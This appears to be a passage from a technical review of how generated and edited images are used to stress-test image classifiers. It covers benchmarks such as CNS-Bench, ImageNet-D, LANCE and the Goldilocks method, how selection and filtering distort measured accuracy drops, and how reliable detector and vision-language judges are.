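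$$v_c=\arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\left\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_k,k,v)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $z_k$ is a photograph's latent after the program adds noise $\epsilon$ up to level $k$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise when the prompt contains $v$. After 3,000 steps, $v$ can replace the word "plate" in any prompt. It can capture details a tester wouldn't think to write down, such as the food on the plates or the subspecies of a wolf. Vendrow and colleagues named the result ImageNet* and used it to generate baseline pictures and 23 kinds of shifted ones.

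Dünkel and colleagues used such learned words for the 100 categories, and ResNet-50's accuracy on them rose from 68% to 74%. The words also lowered the Fréchet inception distance to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1, but a sizeable gap remains.

Generators sometimes leave out the object or the shift, so Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to discard such pictures. About 93% of the baseline pictures survived, compared with 80% of those in grass, 48% of those in rain and 30% of those with an added person. Because some categories lost many more pictures than others, the researchers averaged within each category first and used only the set $C$ of categories with at least five surviving shifted pictures:

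$$\text{drop}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left(A_c^{\text{base}}-A_c^{\text{shift}}\right)$$

$A_c$ is the accuracy on category $c$. This keeps the mix of categories the same in both sets, but not necessarily the mix of pictures within a category. If CLIP keeps the clearest 30% of the pictures with a person and the clearest 93% of the baseline pictures, the measured drop will be too small.

The researchers also measured how much a model's accuracy under each shift varies with its baseline accuracy. On average, showing objects in water lowered accuracy about as much as showing them in studio lighting. But models with higher baseline accuracy did much better in water, while baseline accuracy made less difference under studio lighting.

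### An adjustable amount of snow

Adding "in heavy snow" to a prompt controls whether snow appears but not how much, and may also rearrange the whole picture. Dünkel and colleagues built CNS-Bench to vary a shift gradually. Its 14 shifts consist of eight styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six kinds of weather, including snow, fog and sandstorms.

The severity control is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that the program adds to the generator's own. "Low-rank" means that each added matrix is the product of two thin ones, so it needs few numbers. A rank-4 change to a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 takes 8,000 numbers instead of a million. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, the adapted weights are

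$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

where the scale $s$ sets the severity. At $s=0$ the generator is unchanged. Training aims for

$$p_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)\propto p_\theta(x\mid c)\,p_\theta(x\mid c_+)^{\eta}$$

where $c$ is the category, $c_+$ is the category with the shift, and $\eta$ is a fixed weight. The adapted generator should favour pictures that fit both "husky" and "husky in heavy snow". Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each category and shift, 1,400 in all, because snow on a husky looks different from snow on a grand piano.

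The adapter stays off for the first 25% of the denoising steps. The early steps largely determine the layout and the later ones fill in the appearance, so pictures that start from the same noise show roughly the same object in the same place at every adapter scale. This recovers some of the advantage of editing, because each shifted picture has an unshifted counterpart.

For each adapter, the researchers used 50 random starting points and six scales from 0 to 2.5, for a total of 420,000 pictures. An automatic filter removed pictures that no longer showed the category, leaving 192,168, or 32,028 per scale. The remaining pictures are probably easier than average, because ResNet-50 scored 91% on the unshifted ones, compared with 74% in the earlier check of unfiltered pictures.

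The researchers tested more than 40 classifiers, and the table gives accuracy over all 14 shifts for six of them. DeiT3 is a vision transformer trained with a newer recipe than the plain ViT, and VMamba is a state-space model, a more recent alternative to transformers.

| Classifier | Scale 0 (%) | Scale 1.0 (%) | Scale 1.5 (%) | Scale 2.0 (%) | Scale 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
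| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| VMamba-B | 91 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |

CLIP starts four points behind ResNet-50 and finishes ten points ahead, so a test at a single severity could rank either model first. Rankings also change within individual shifts. The plain ViT lost less accuracy than the other architectures on mild painting styles but more on strong ones. Some changes in rank may be due to chance, because Dünkel and colleagues count two models as different whenever their one-sigma intervals don't overlap, which is a lenient standard.

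As with ImageNet-C, the ranking of models depends on the measure. VMamba has the lowest relative corruption error of the five architectures the researchers compared directly (0.574, against 0.610 for DeiT3 and 0.686 for ConvNeXt), but ConvNeXt has the lowest ordinary corruption error. The researchers also conclude that pretraining without labels helps more than extra labelled photographs. Two of their three label-free methods support this, but the third, MAE, had a relative error of 0.732, slightly worse than the 0.722 for a ViT pretrained on the larger labelled set.

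The scale measures how strongly the adapter acts, which is not quite the same as the amount of snow. At scale 1.0, people could clearly see the shift in only 24% of pictures, so the small drops there partly reflect shifts that hardly appeared. Raising the scale by 0.5 increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the requested shift in only 73% of cases.

Gradual severity also allows a new measure, the failure point. For a classifier $f$ and a series of pictures $X(S)$ of category $c$, it is the smallest scale at which the classifier is wrong:

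$$s_{\text{fail}}=\min\{S: f(X(S))\neq c\}$$

Failures build up gradually under snow, but many classifiers fail abruptly at scale 1.5 under the cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that they may be switching to "comic book", an ImageNet category. That answer is scored as wrong, even though it's a fair description of the picture. The measure also ignores recoveries, so a picture that a classifier gets wrong at 1.5 and right at 2.0 still has a failure point of 1.5.

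Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that failures "cannot always be solely attributed to the targeted nuisance concept". Their adapters learn whatever the generator associates with a husky in heavy snow, which might include a harness or dim light as well as the snow. The researchers attribute this to biases in CLIP's training data, since the generator's text encoder is based on CLIP. *DriftScope* (2026) describes a similar problem in adapted generators in general, where training for one change also shifts other concepts. It compares images generated from the same prompts before and after adaptation, so any gap between the generator and real photographs affects both sets. A tester could do the same with CNS-Bench by comparing images at scale 0 and scale 2.5 for differences in harnesses, people or lighting.

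### ImageNet-D and the pictures that four models got wrong

CNS-Bench sets the severity in advance and measures the resulting drop in accuracy, while other researchers search for difficult pictures. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) combined 113 object categories with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field" or "a knitted backpack". They kept only the pictures that four models all misclassified. Such models are called surrogates because they stand in for the models to be tested later. People then removed pictures that were of poor quality, showed more than one category or didn't match their label, which left 4,835.

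Before selection, the CLIP ViT-L/14 model scored between 93.8% and 95.8% on the three kinds of change, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet photographs. After selection, a smaller CLIP model that wasn't a surrogate scored 21.9%, and ResNet-101 scored 12.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a large accuracy drop from ImageNet, but unusual backgrounds and materials evidently caused few errors in the full set of pictures, at least for the larger CLIP model.

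The researchers also applied their selection rule to ordinary ImageNet photographs, keeping those the surrogate models got wrong. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 are vision-language models from 2023.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs (%) | Photographs that the surrogates got wrong (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

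Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that generated pictures are as good as photographs for finding failures that models share. The same result is also the best evidence that selection can produce the whole drop. Nobody changed the background, texture or material of those photographs, yet CLIP's accuracy fell by 57 points, more than on ImageNet-D. The comparison is imperfect because people removed bad labels from ImageNet-D and may not have done so for the photographs.

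LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 had to choose between the correct category and the wrong category that a surrogate CLIP model rated most likely. Random guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA did no better than chance.

A training experiment suggests that the look of generated pictures matters as well. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on either extra ImageNet photographs or the same number of generated pictures that the surrogates had classified correctly. The network trained on generated pictures scored 17.5 points higher on ImageNet-D (27.9% against 10.4%), but only 1.3 points higher on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in varied settings. Some of the larger gain may come from learning ImageNet-D's backgrounds and materials, and some from adapting to the look of the generator's pictures, which wouldn't help with photographs.

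### Compounding edits in the Goldilocks method

Sivakumar and colleagues also select difficult pictures, but they use each result to plan the next attempt. Their method is named after the Goldilocks zone between changes that are too small and too large. It has three rounds, which they call depths, and each round has four steps.

1. The language model GPT-6 Luna writes ten variations of the current caption. In the first round, each variation adds a companion for the object, changes one of its properties or changes its surroundings.
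2. A smaller language model discards captions with a perplexity of 80 or more.
3. Stable Diffusion XL makes one picture per remaining caption, and a detector called OWL-ViT discards pictures in which it can't find the labelled object.
4. A surrogate, usually ResNet-50, classifies the rest. The picture with the highest loss wins, and its caption goes into the next round with its edits locked.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a caption of $N$ words or word pieces $w_1,\dots,w_N$,

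$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A limit of 80 removes garbled captions, but a fluent caption can still describe an absurd scene. In one example, the dragonfly is perched on a porcelain teacup against a blurred pond, "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets". The loss in the last step is high when the surrogate gives the correct label a low probability.

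The researchers tested classifiers on five datasets, including ImageNet, Food-101 and Stanford Cars. The next table shows accuracy on the ImageNet version for each of three generators, averaged over ResNet-50, ViT-B, ConvNeXt and CLIP.

| Generator | Depth 1 (%) | Depth 2 (%) | Depth 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 77.0 | 49.5 | 24.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.3 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
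| PixArt-Σ | 61.3 | 40.5 | 21.3 |

With the main generator, the second round lowered accuracy by 27.5 points and the third by another 25.5. Another comparison, apparently with the same generator and settings, gave 31.6% at depth 3, so the depth-3 figure is uncertain by several points. Vision-language models lost about 23% on average, and up to about 41%, when answering questions about pictures made in a similar way.

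It is also unclear how selectively the scored pictures were chosen. The procedure should leave one picture per source photograph at each depth, but the paper reports 178,170 ImageNet pictures from 9,950 photographs, or about six per photograph at each depth. If the accuracy figures include pictures that were not selected in their round, selection explains less of the drop.

### How much of the drop comes from choosing

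Picking the hardest of several pictures lowers accuracy even if the captions are all the same. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction $p$ of pictures wrong, independently of one another. If a tester makes $n$ pictures and keeps the hardest, the chance that the classifier gets it wrong is roughly

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A surrogate with a 10% error rate has a 65% chance of misclassifying at least one of ten pictures, if its errors are independent. A different model will do better than the surrogate on the chosen picture, because their errors only partly overlap, but it will still do worse than on a random one.

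To check whether generated pictures are hard in themselves, Sivakumar and colleagues made plain pictures from the label alone. Accuracy on these stayed within about one point of accuracy on photographs, or improved. This is good evidence that generation alone doesn't cause the large drops, but the plain pictures didn't go through the same selection as the edited ones. A fairer control would be to make ten plain pictures for each label, apply the same detector and keep the one with the highest surrogate loss. Any further drop on the edited pictures would then be easier to attribute to the edits.

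Selecting pictures that models get wrong also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 2% of a large set of pictures lack the labelled object, and a classifier is marked wrong on all of those and on 5% of the correctly labelled pictures. Bad labels then make up about 29% of its failures. Requiring several models to fail makes this worse. If all the models misclassify only 1% of the correctly labelled pictures, bad labels make up about 67% of the shared failures. Selection also concentrates pictures with generation errors, such as a violin merged with its case.

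Experiments on language models provide direct evidence of this. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the examples that were easy for a given model from four text datasets, repeating the process with 18 different models. Human annotators disagreed on an unusually large share of the remaining examples. On a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of models depended heavily on which model was used as the filter, and scores fell the most for models built on the same base as the filter.

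That instability is a reason to distrust small differences on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues found that training methods such as AugMix, which help on ImageNet-C, did not help ResNet-50 on their set, and they argue that ImageNet-C is a poor guide to robustness. But all versions of the network scored between 8.8% and 10.2%, on pictures chosen partly because another ResNet-50 had failed on them. When every version scores this low, the results reveal little about which one is more robust.

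The natural remedy is to check the labels. Zhang and colleagues used people, first graduate students and then 679 online workers, who agreed with the labels in about 91% of cases on a sample. Sivakumar and colleagues used the detector, and tested it by asking seven people about 699 pictures generated without it. The detector's results matched the people's answers on 521 pictures, but it rejected 99 that contained the object and passed 79 that didn't.

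The paper calls the detector's 84% score recall in one place and precision in another. Precision is more plausible, because if the score were recall, the other counts would imply that the detector passed 79 of the 80 pictures without the object, making it almost useless as a filter. A precision of 84% means that about one in six accepted pictures lacked the object and so had the wrong label. That share is probably higher in the final test if the people saw the pictures before the surrogate chose from them.

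The researchers' other defence is transfer: the pictures are also hard for models that weren't used to choose them. Six different surrogates all produced pictures that lowered other models' accuracy, which shows that the failures aren't quirks of a single model. It doesn't show that the labels are right, because a picture labelled "dragonfly" with no dragonfly in it will count against every model tested on it.

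The difficulty of particular edits transferred to other models. When the captions included a hot-air balloon, all six surrogates often selected that picture as the hardest, 569 times in total. Three other models were 11.9 points less accurate on those pictures than on other variations of the same photographs. The surrogates rarely selected edits that added salt flats, which make a plain background, and accuracy was 8.3 points higher on those pictures. These comparisons are more informative than the overall drop because both groups are generated, edited pictures.

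But an error on the picture with the balloon may not show a weakness in recognising dragonflies. ImageNet has a balloon category and allows only one label per picture, so a classifier that answers "balloon" can correctly name an object in the picture and still be marked wrong. Adding a companion object also lowered accuracy more than any other kind of edit. ImageNet-D partly avoids this problem by requiring each picture to contain a single category.

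### From failures to a failure rate

A search of this kind can still establish that a failure exists, especially if the failure also occurs on real photographs. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, searched without captions. They adjusted the generator's starting noise and prompt vectors directly to find pictures $x$ on which two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, disagreed as much as possible about a label $y$:

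$$\max_{x}\ \left[p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)\right]$$

With a CLIP model as $f$ and a ConvNeXt as $g$, the search produced images of waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron" and images of spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then found real web photographs of the same scenes, and CLIP made the same mistakes on the examples they show. The generator's artifacts therefore can't explain the mistakes, though a few examples aren't enough to tell how common the mistakes are.

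A tester can estimate an error rate by using the search to form hypotheses and then generating new pictures to test them. If a caption with a telephone booth looks difficult, the tester can generate several hundred pictures from it with new starting noise, check the labels and count every valid picture, whether or not the models classify it correctly. The same number of pictures without the booth gives the baseline. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) suits this approach because it searches for combinations of shifts that cause errors, rather than for single pictures, and a tester can always generate more pictures of a combination.

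It is also possible to search for failures and estimate their frequency at once. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for language models with importance sampling, which tests failure-prone cases more often and then gives each one less weight. Let $P(z)$ be how often a kind of case $z$ should occur, $Q(z)$ how often the tester draws it, and $f(z)$ equal 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate from $N$ cases drawn from $Q$ is

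$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(z_i)\frac{P(z_i)}{Q(z_i)}$$

Suppose 90% of the intended scenes are ordinary, with a failure rate of 2%, and 10% are cluttered, with a failure rate of 40%. The true overall failure rate is 5.8%. A tester who uses equal numbers of ordinary and cluttered pictures sees a failure rate of 21%. Weighting each ordinary failure by 0.9/0.5 and each cluttered failure by 0.1/0.5 corrects the estimate to 5.8%.

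The method works only if every case that could fail has a known, nonzero chance of being drawn. ImageNet-D and the Goldilocks method don't meet this condition because they discard the easier pictures, and no weighting of the remaining ones can correct for that. A tester who wants a failure rate has to keep the rejected pictures, or at least count them. Even then, the rate applies only to pictures from that generator and to the mix of scenes in $P$, which the tester has to choose.

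## Checking that the label and the intended change survived

Anyone who tests a model on edited or generated images has to know whether each image still shows the labelled object and whether the requested change, and no other, was made. An image can pass one of these checks and fail the other. When Prabhu and colleagues turned a typewriter into a stapler, the edit worked but removed the space bar, which was the labelled object. When they asked for a middle-aged woman in a photograph labelled "miniskirt", the generator changed the woman's clothes as well as her age.

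People are the best judges of whether the label and the intended change survived, but a large test can have hundreds of thousands of images. Testers therefore usually compute a score for each image and discard those that score badly, which can itself change the measured accuracy drop.

### Similarity scores

With CLIP's vectors for images and text, a program can measure how well an image $I$ matches a prompt $p$ such as "a picture of a husky":

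$$A_{\text{text}}=\cos\left(\mathrm{CLIP}_{\text{img}}(I),\,\mathrm{CLIP}_{\text{text}}(p)\right)$$

The score takes little compute but is rough. CNS-Bench (Dünkel et al.) uses a threshold that rejects about 10% of ImageNet's own photographs. Heavy snow can also lower the score while the dog is still clearly visible. To allow for this, CNS-Bench also compares each image with a second prompt that mentions the snow.

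If the image has an unchanged counterpart, the program can compare the two directly. The score is the cosine similarity $\cos(F_0,F_k)$, where $F_0$ and $F_k$ are an encoder's feature vectors for the original and the changed image. It measures how much the image changed but not what changed, so adding heavy snow or removing a dog can lower it.

LANCE's CLIP directional similarity, the cosine $s$ between the change in the image and the change in the caption, comes closer to checking the edit itself. Let $a$ be the length of the part of the image's change that points the same way as the caption's, and $r$ the length of the rest. For a change in the right direction,

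$$s=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+r^2}}$$

LANCE accepts an edit at $s=0.2$, where $r$ is $\sqrt{1/0.2^2-1}\approx 4.9$ times $a$. In CLIP's space, the rest of the change can be nearly five times as large as the requested part. Image and text vectors line up poorly even for good edits, so not all of the rest is damage, and a much higher threshold would probably reject many good edits. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the change, so a barely visible edit can score as well as a strong one. These limits make the score better suited to choosing among several attempts at an edit than to certifying that one succeeded. LANCE's settings also include a minimum similarity of 0.7 between the edited image and the original.

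### How a filter biases the drop

A loose filter leaves in images that no longer show the labelled object. The model is marked wrong on these even when it correctly identifies what they show, so the drop in accuracy looks larger than it is. A strict filter removes those images but also some valid ones, especially unusual ones that classifiers often misclassify, so the drop looks smaller than it is.

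Dünkel and colleagues measured both kinds of error on hand-labelled images. A filter based on CLIP text similarity removed 90% of the images that had lost their class, but also 36% of the valid ones. Their own filter combines two text scores with two image-feature scores, one from CLIP and one from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. It discards an image when at least two of the four are too low. It removed 88% of the images that had lost their class and only 12% of the valid ones.

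An invented example shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 edited images have lost their class, and that a classifier gets 80% of the 900 valid images right and all the other images wrong. Of the valid images that each filter removes, suppose the classifier gets 37% wrong, compared with 20% of valid images overall.

| Filter | Images kept that lost their class | Valid images kept | Measured accuracy (%) |
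|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 72.0 |
| CLIP text | 10 | 576 | 88.1 |
| Combined | 12 | 792 | 81.1 |

The correct figure is 80%. The drop is 8 points too large with no filter and 8 points too small with the CLIP filter, although both filters remove nearly all the bad images.

The real results followed this pattern. ResNet-50's accuracy curve on images that passed the combined filter was close to its curve on the hand-labelled images. Accuracy fell less on CLIP-filtered images and was much lower on unfiltered ones.

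To make the labelled set, the researchers generated 24,000 images with varying amounts of snow or cartoon style. They dropped every series whose unshifted image was poor, which left about 18,000. They accepted an image as valid if a DINOv2 classifier and at least one of three others recognised it and its text score was high enough. Fourteen graduate students labelled the remaining 2,700, two to each image. At scale 1.0, 2,906 of 2,966 images clearly showed their class, but only 2,110 did at the strongest scale. Without a filter, more than a quarter of the images at that scale would have had a doubtful label.

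The published rates may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers seem to have set the thresholds on the same labelled images they used to measure the rates. But a separate check of the finished benchmark found that only 3 of 300 images didn't show their class. That 1% is an average over all severities, and the share is probably larger at the highest severity.

None of this shows that the shift is visible. People could clearly see it in 49% of images at scale 1.5, 76% at scale 2.0, and only 84% even at the strongest scale.

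### Detectors and missing parts

An object detector can look for the labelled object directly, as in the Goldilocks method. This works less well when the label depends on a part of an object, such as the space bar on a typewriter. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from objects in real photographs, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. They made 452 pairs of original and edited images and tested detectors and vision-language models on whether the part was visible.

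The detectors barely distinguished images with the part from images without it. OWLv2, the best of the three, detected the part in 86% of the originals but also in 74% of the images where the part was missing. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Another detector, Grounding DINO, scored 0.49.

Nine current vision-language models did better but were still unreliable. They answered correctly on 94% to 100% of the original images, but noticed the missing part in only 40% to 70% of the edited ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and GPT-6.1 Sol noticed the missing part in 47%. People noticed it in 98%, which is somewhat generous because the same people's answers decided which images needed re-editing. There were 73 missing parts that none of the models noticed, so no vote among them would have caught those. When Luo and colleagues correctly told the models that a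 detector had failed to find the part, 44% to 85% of their wrong answers stayed wrong, depending on the model.

The models seem to rely on what such an object normally has. They would probably be better at detecting that a whole dog had disappeared. But when a label names a part, a tester shouldn't rely on a model to confirm that the part is still there.

### Vision-language judges

Testers increasingly use a vision-language model to check both the label and the intended change. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), the model compares the images before and after each edit to check whether the change was "clearly and visibly applied" and whether anything else changed, such as the shape when only the colour was meant to change. If the model rejects the image, it rewrites the instruction and the generator tries again, up to ten times.

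Retrying is risky when an edit is nearly impossible. Suppose the generator succeeds on 5% of attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of good images and 20% of bad ones. Each attempt then has a 23.5% chance of acceptance, and about 81% of accepted images are bad. After ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one acceptance is 93%. The hardest edits would therefore almost always end up in the test, usually with a bad image. Better instructions on each attempt should reduce the problem, and reporting how many attempts each image took would also help.

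How well judges agree with people depends on the task. In *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark of image editors, Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority of five human raters in roughly 80% of cases and was stricter than they were about subtle changes. That strictness may help in a stress test, where a subtle side effect can matter, but it may also remove valid images.

A judge that agrees with people can still be unreliable. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, added irrelevant cues to 1,196 edited images or to the judges' instructions and measured how the ratings changed. A false claim that most evaluators liked the edit raised the ratings of all five judges. A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture had more effect than a change in the brightness or saturation of the whole image. When a judge had to choose the better of two edits, swapping their order reversed up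 to 60.9% of the choices, while repeating the same comparison with that judge reversed only 10.5%. Order matters less when a judge accepts or rejects one edit, but a tester who uses a judge to pick the best of several attempts should run each comparison in both orders.

Huang and colleagues also used models to check that the cues had left the edits intact. They tested these models on 780 images with no added cue, to count false alarms, and on images with deliberately damaged edits, to count misses. A tester can calibrate a judge for a stress test in the same way, using some edits that are known to be good and others that have lost the object, failed to make the change or altered something else. The judge's error rates on these edits show how far to trust it on the rest.

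### The raters' view of LANCE's edits

Before checking LANCE's images, Prabhu and colleagues read 500 edited captions and found that 89% changed the intended kind of thing. The filter that protects the label wrongly let through only 1.6% of captions. But a caption that is harmless in itself can still remove the labelled object from the image. For example, the filter passed an edit that changed a typewriter into a painting, which would probably remove the labelled space bar.

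For the images, they asked 15 outside raters about a random sample of 50, with ten for each kind of edit.

| Kind of edit | Edit success (out of 5) | Only relevant changes (out of 5) | Label still plausible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 3.8 | 4.7 | 97 |
| Object | 3.6 | 4.5 | 94 |
| Adjective | 4.1 | 4.6 | 99 |
| Domain | 3.7 | 4.7 | 93 |
| Background | 3.3 | 4.4 | 93 |
| All | 3.7 | 4.5 | 95 |

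The raters also gave the images 4.2 out of 5 for realism. Background edits had the lowest success score because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region. They also affected the classifiers most, followed by domain edits, and these two kinds tied for the lowest label score. With ten images of each kind, this pattern could easily be chance, but it is a reason to check labels separately for each kind of edit.

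The researchers describe five common failures:

- The edit makes the label doubtful, as when a black howler monkey becomes purple.
- The image is poor, for example with a limb cut off.
- The edit removes the labelled object, as with the stapler.
- The generator adds a stereotype, such as a muscular build for a lifeguard.
- The new caption makes no visual sense, as when "photo" becomes "video".

The accuracy drop will be too large if an image no longer matches its label, and too small if the intended change barely shows, as may happen when the caption changes "photo" to "video".

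### How much of LANCE's drop could be label damage

If 95% of the edited images kept their label, about 5% lost it. Let $\lambda$ be that share, $A_0$ the model's accuracy on the original photographs behind those images, and $A_1$ the share of the damaged images on which the model still gives the old label. Label damage alone then causes a drop of

$$\lambda\,(A_0-A_1)$$

ResNet-50 was right on about 80% of the originals. If it never gives the old label after the damage, the drop is $0.05\times(0.80-0)=0.04$, or 4 points out of the 5.8 that Prabhu and colleagues measured. The same calculation for the other classifiers gives:

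| Model | Measured drop (points) | Largest possible share from label damage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| ViT-B | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| CLIP | 8.0 | 2.8 |

Label damage could account for ConvNeXt's whole drop, but for only about a third of CLIP's.

These are upper limits for a 5% rate, and the true effect may be much smaller. If ResNet-50 still gives the old label on half the damaged images, its figure falls to 1.5 points. The calculation also assumes that ResNet-50 was as accurate on the photographs used to make the damaged images as on the rest.

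The 5% is uncertain because it comes from only 50 images. If they were a simple random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. Label damage could cause at most 1.6 points of ResNet-50's drop at the low end and 12 points at the high end, which is more than the whole drop. The raters also faced a lenient test, since they judged only whether the old label was still plausible.

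Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that such failures can confound the drop, but they consider the problem largely mitigated because the failures are rare. This is reasonable for CLIP, but the drops for the other three classifiers are small enough that even rare failures could matter. The researchers looked through all 781 edited images for ethical problems and removed eight. If they had checked the labels at the same time, they would have had a count of the failures instead of a rough limit.

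### Scoring the realism of synthetic weather

An edited image can keep its label and show the requested rain but still not look like a real rainy street. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) scored the realism of fog, rain, snow and night added to 40 clear-day photographs from a car's camera. It compared two image-processing libraries, imgaug and albumentations, with four generative editors. Three vision-language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each compared the edited image with the original, and accepted the edit only if the weather looked real and the rest of the scene had stayed the same.

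| Method | Accepted by all three judges on average (%) | Accepted by the Gemini judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 94.8 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.2 | 74.4 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.8 | 62.5 |
| Flux Kontext | 62.6 | 38.1 |
| imgaug | 26.3 | 1.3 |
| albumentations | 24.2 | 1.3 |

The libraries came close to an editor only in fog, where their acceptance rates were 62% and 64%, compared with 74% for Flux. Flux was good at snow, but its acceptance rate at night was only 18% because it made many scenes almost black.

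The judges also rated real photographs of bad weather and accepted 100% for night, 99% for fog, 93% for rain and 92% for snow. They accepted Qwen's rain edits at the same rate as real rain. But they rated the real photographs only for realism, without comparing them to a clear-day original, so the two rates aren't quite comparable. The result also depends heavily on the judge. Gemini accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 85% of the edits by Qwen, the best editor. It may have detected flaws that the other two judges missed.

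Agreement between judges was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 between Claude and Gemini (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The four editors ranked in the same order with or without the Gemini judge, which supports Ruck and colleagues' advice to use the scores to rank methods, not as absolute measures of quality.

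They did not compare the judges with people. They cite correlations of about 0.72 to 0.94 between model and human scores from an earlier benchmark of general image editing, but warn that these may not carry over to weather.

The reasons for rejection are more useful for a stress test than the overall scores. When a judge rejected an imgaug image, it was almost always because the weather looked fake. GPT-Image-1's and Qwen's weather usually looked real, and most of their rejections were for altered content. In one case, Qwen added convincing fog but also removed a car and a van from the road. Under the original labels, a vehicle detector would lose points for correctly reporting no car there. Realism and content preservation therefore need separate scores, and the researchers agree that separate judges would have been a cleaner design.

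They also measured realism with image features. For each kind of weather $k$, they described real photographs by their mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ in CLIP's feature space, and computed how far an edited image $x$ lay from them:

$$d_k(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)}$$

They then subtracted the distance to all the bad-weather photographs together. The resulting score also ranked the generative editors above the libraries, but it failed badly on night images. Some of Flux's nearly black images were closer to real night photographs than convincing edits with street lamps and headlights were. Evidently, a feature distance can be small because an image has the right overall darkness, even when nothing in it is recognisable.

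### Filters with the same blind spots

A filter works best when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the generator and the model under test, but they are often related. Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP-type text encoder, and both the generator and CLIP were trained on captioned web images. If middle-aged women tend to wear certain clothes in those images, the generator may also change the clothes, and CLIP may score the new clothes as part of a successful edit.

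A filter can also favour models related to it. If CLIP removes the images it can't recognise, a CLIP classifier will do well on what is left. Dünkel and colleagues avoided filter models trained on ImageNet so that the filter wouldn't favour the ImageNet classifiers they mainly wanted to compare. But they also tested CLIP and DINOv2 models, and the ten models with the lowest relative corruption errors all belong to those two families. These models may really be more robust, since they learned from far more images, but the filter may also have helped them. The published averages can't separate the two explanations.

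*Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses pretrained models to define the correct answer. Its program alters an image to make the tested classifier fail, and stops when at least two of three pretrained models, including CLIP, no longer assign it the labelled class. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.3% on the original images to 30.6% on the altered ones. The researchers interpret such results as a gap between ordinary classifiers and the pretrained models, but part of that gap is built in because the test keeps only images that most of the pretrained models classify correctly. They acknowledge that the scores are biased towards these models, but argue that this bias is less harmful than relying on a fixed set of test images. Repeating the test with other generators gave similar rankings, which suggests that the choice of generator matters little but doesn't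 address the bias from using pretrained models to select the images.

Using a filter from an unrelated family helps, but most large vision models have learned from overlapping web data. A more dependable remedy is to have people label a random sample of both the images that the filter kept and those it rejected. From these samples, the tester can estimate the number of valid images in each group, $n_{\text{kept}}$ and $n_{\text{rej}}$, and the model's accuracy on them, $A_{\text{kept}}$ and $A_{\text{rej}}$. The accuracy on all valid images is then

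$$A=\frac{n_{\text{kept}}A_{\text{kept}}+n_{\text{rej}}A_{\text{rej}}}{n_{\text{kept}}+n_{\text{rej}}}$$

In the invented example, the CLIP filter kept 576 valid images and rejected 324. The classifier scored 89.6% on the kept images and 63.0% on the rejected ones. Combining the two groups gives the correct accuracy of 80%. A few hundred labels can be enough for a useful estimate if the tester has saved the rejected images.

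## How generators leave artifacts and how vision models respond

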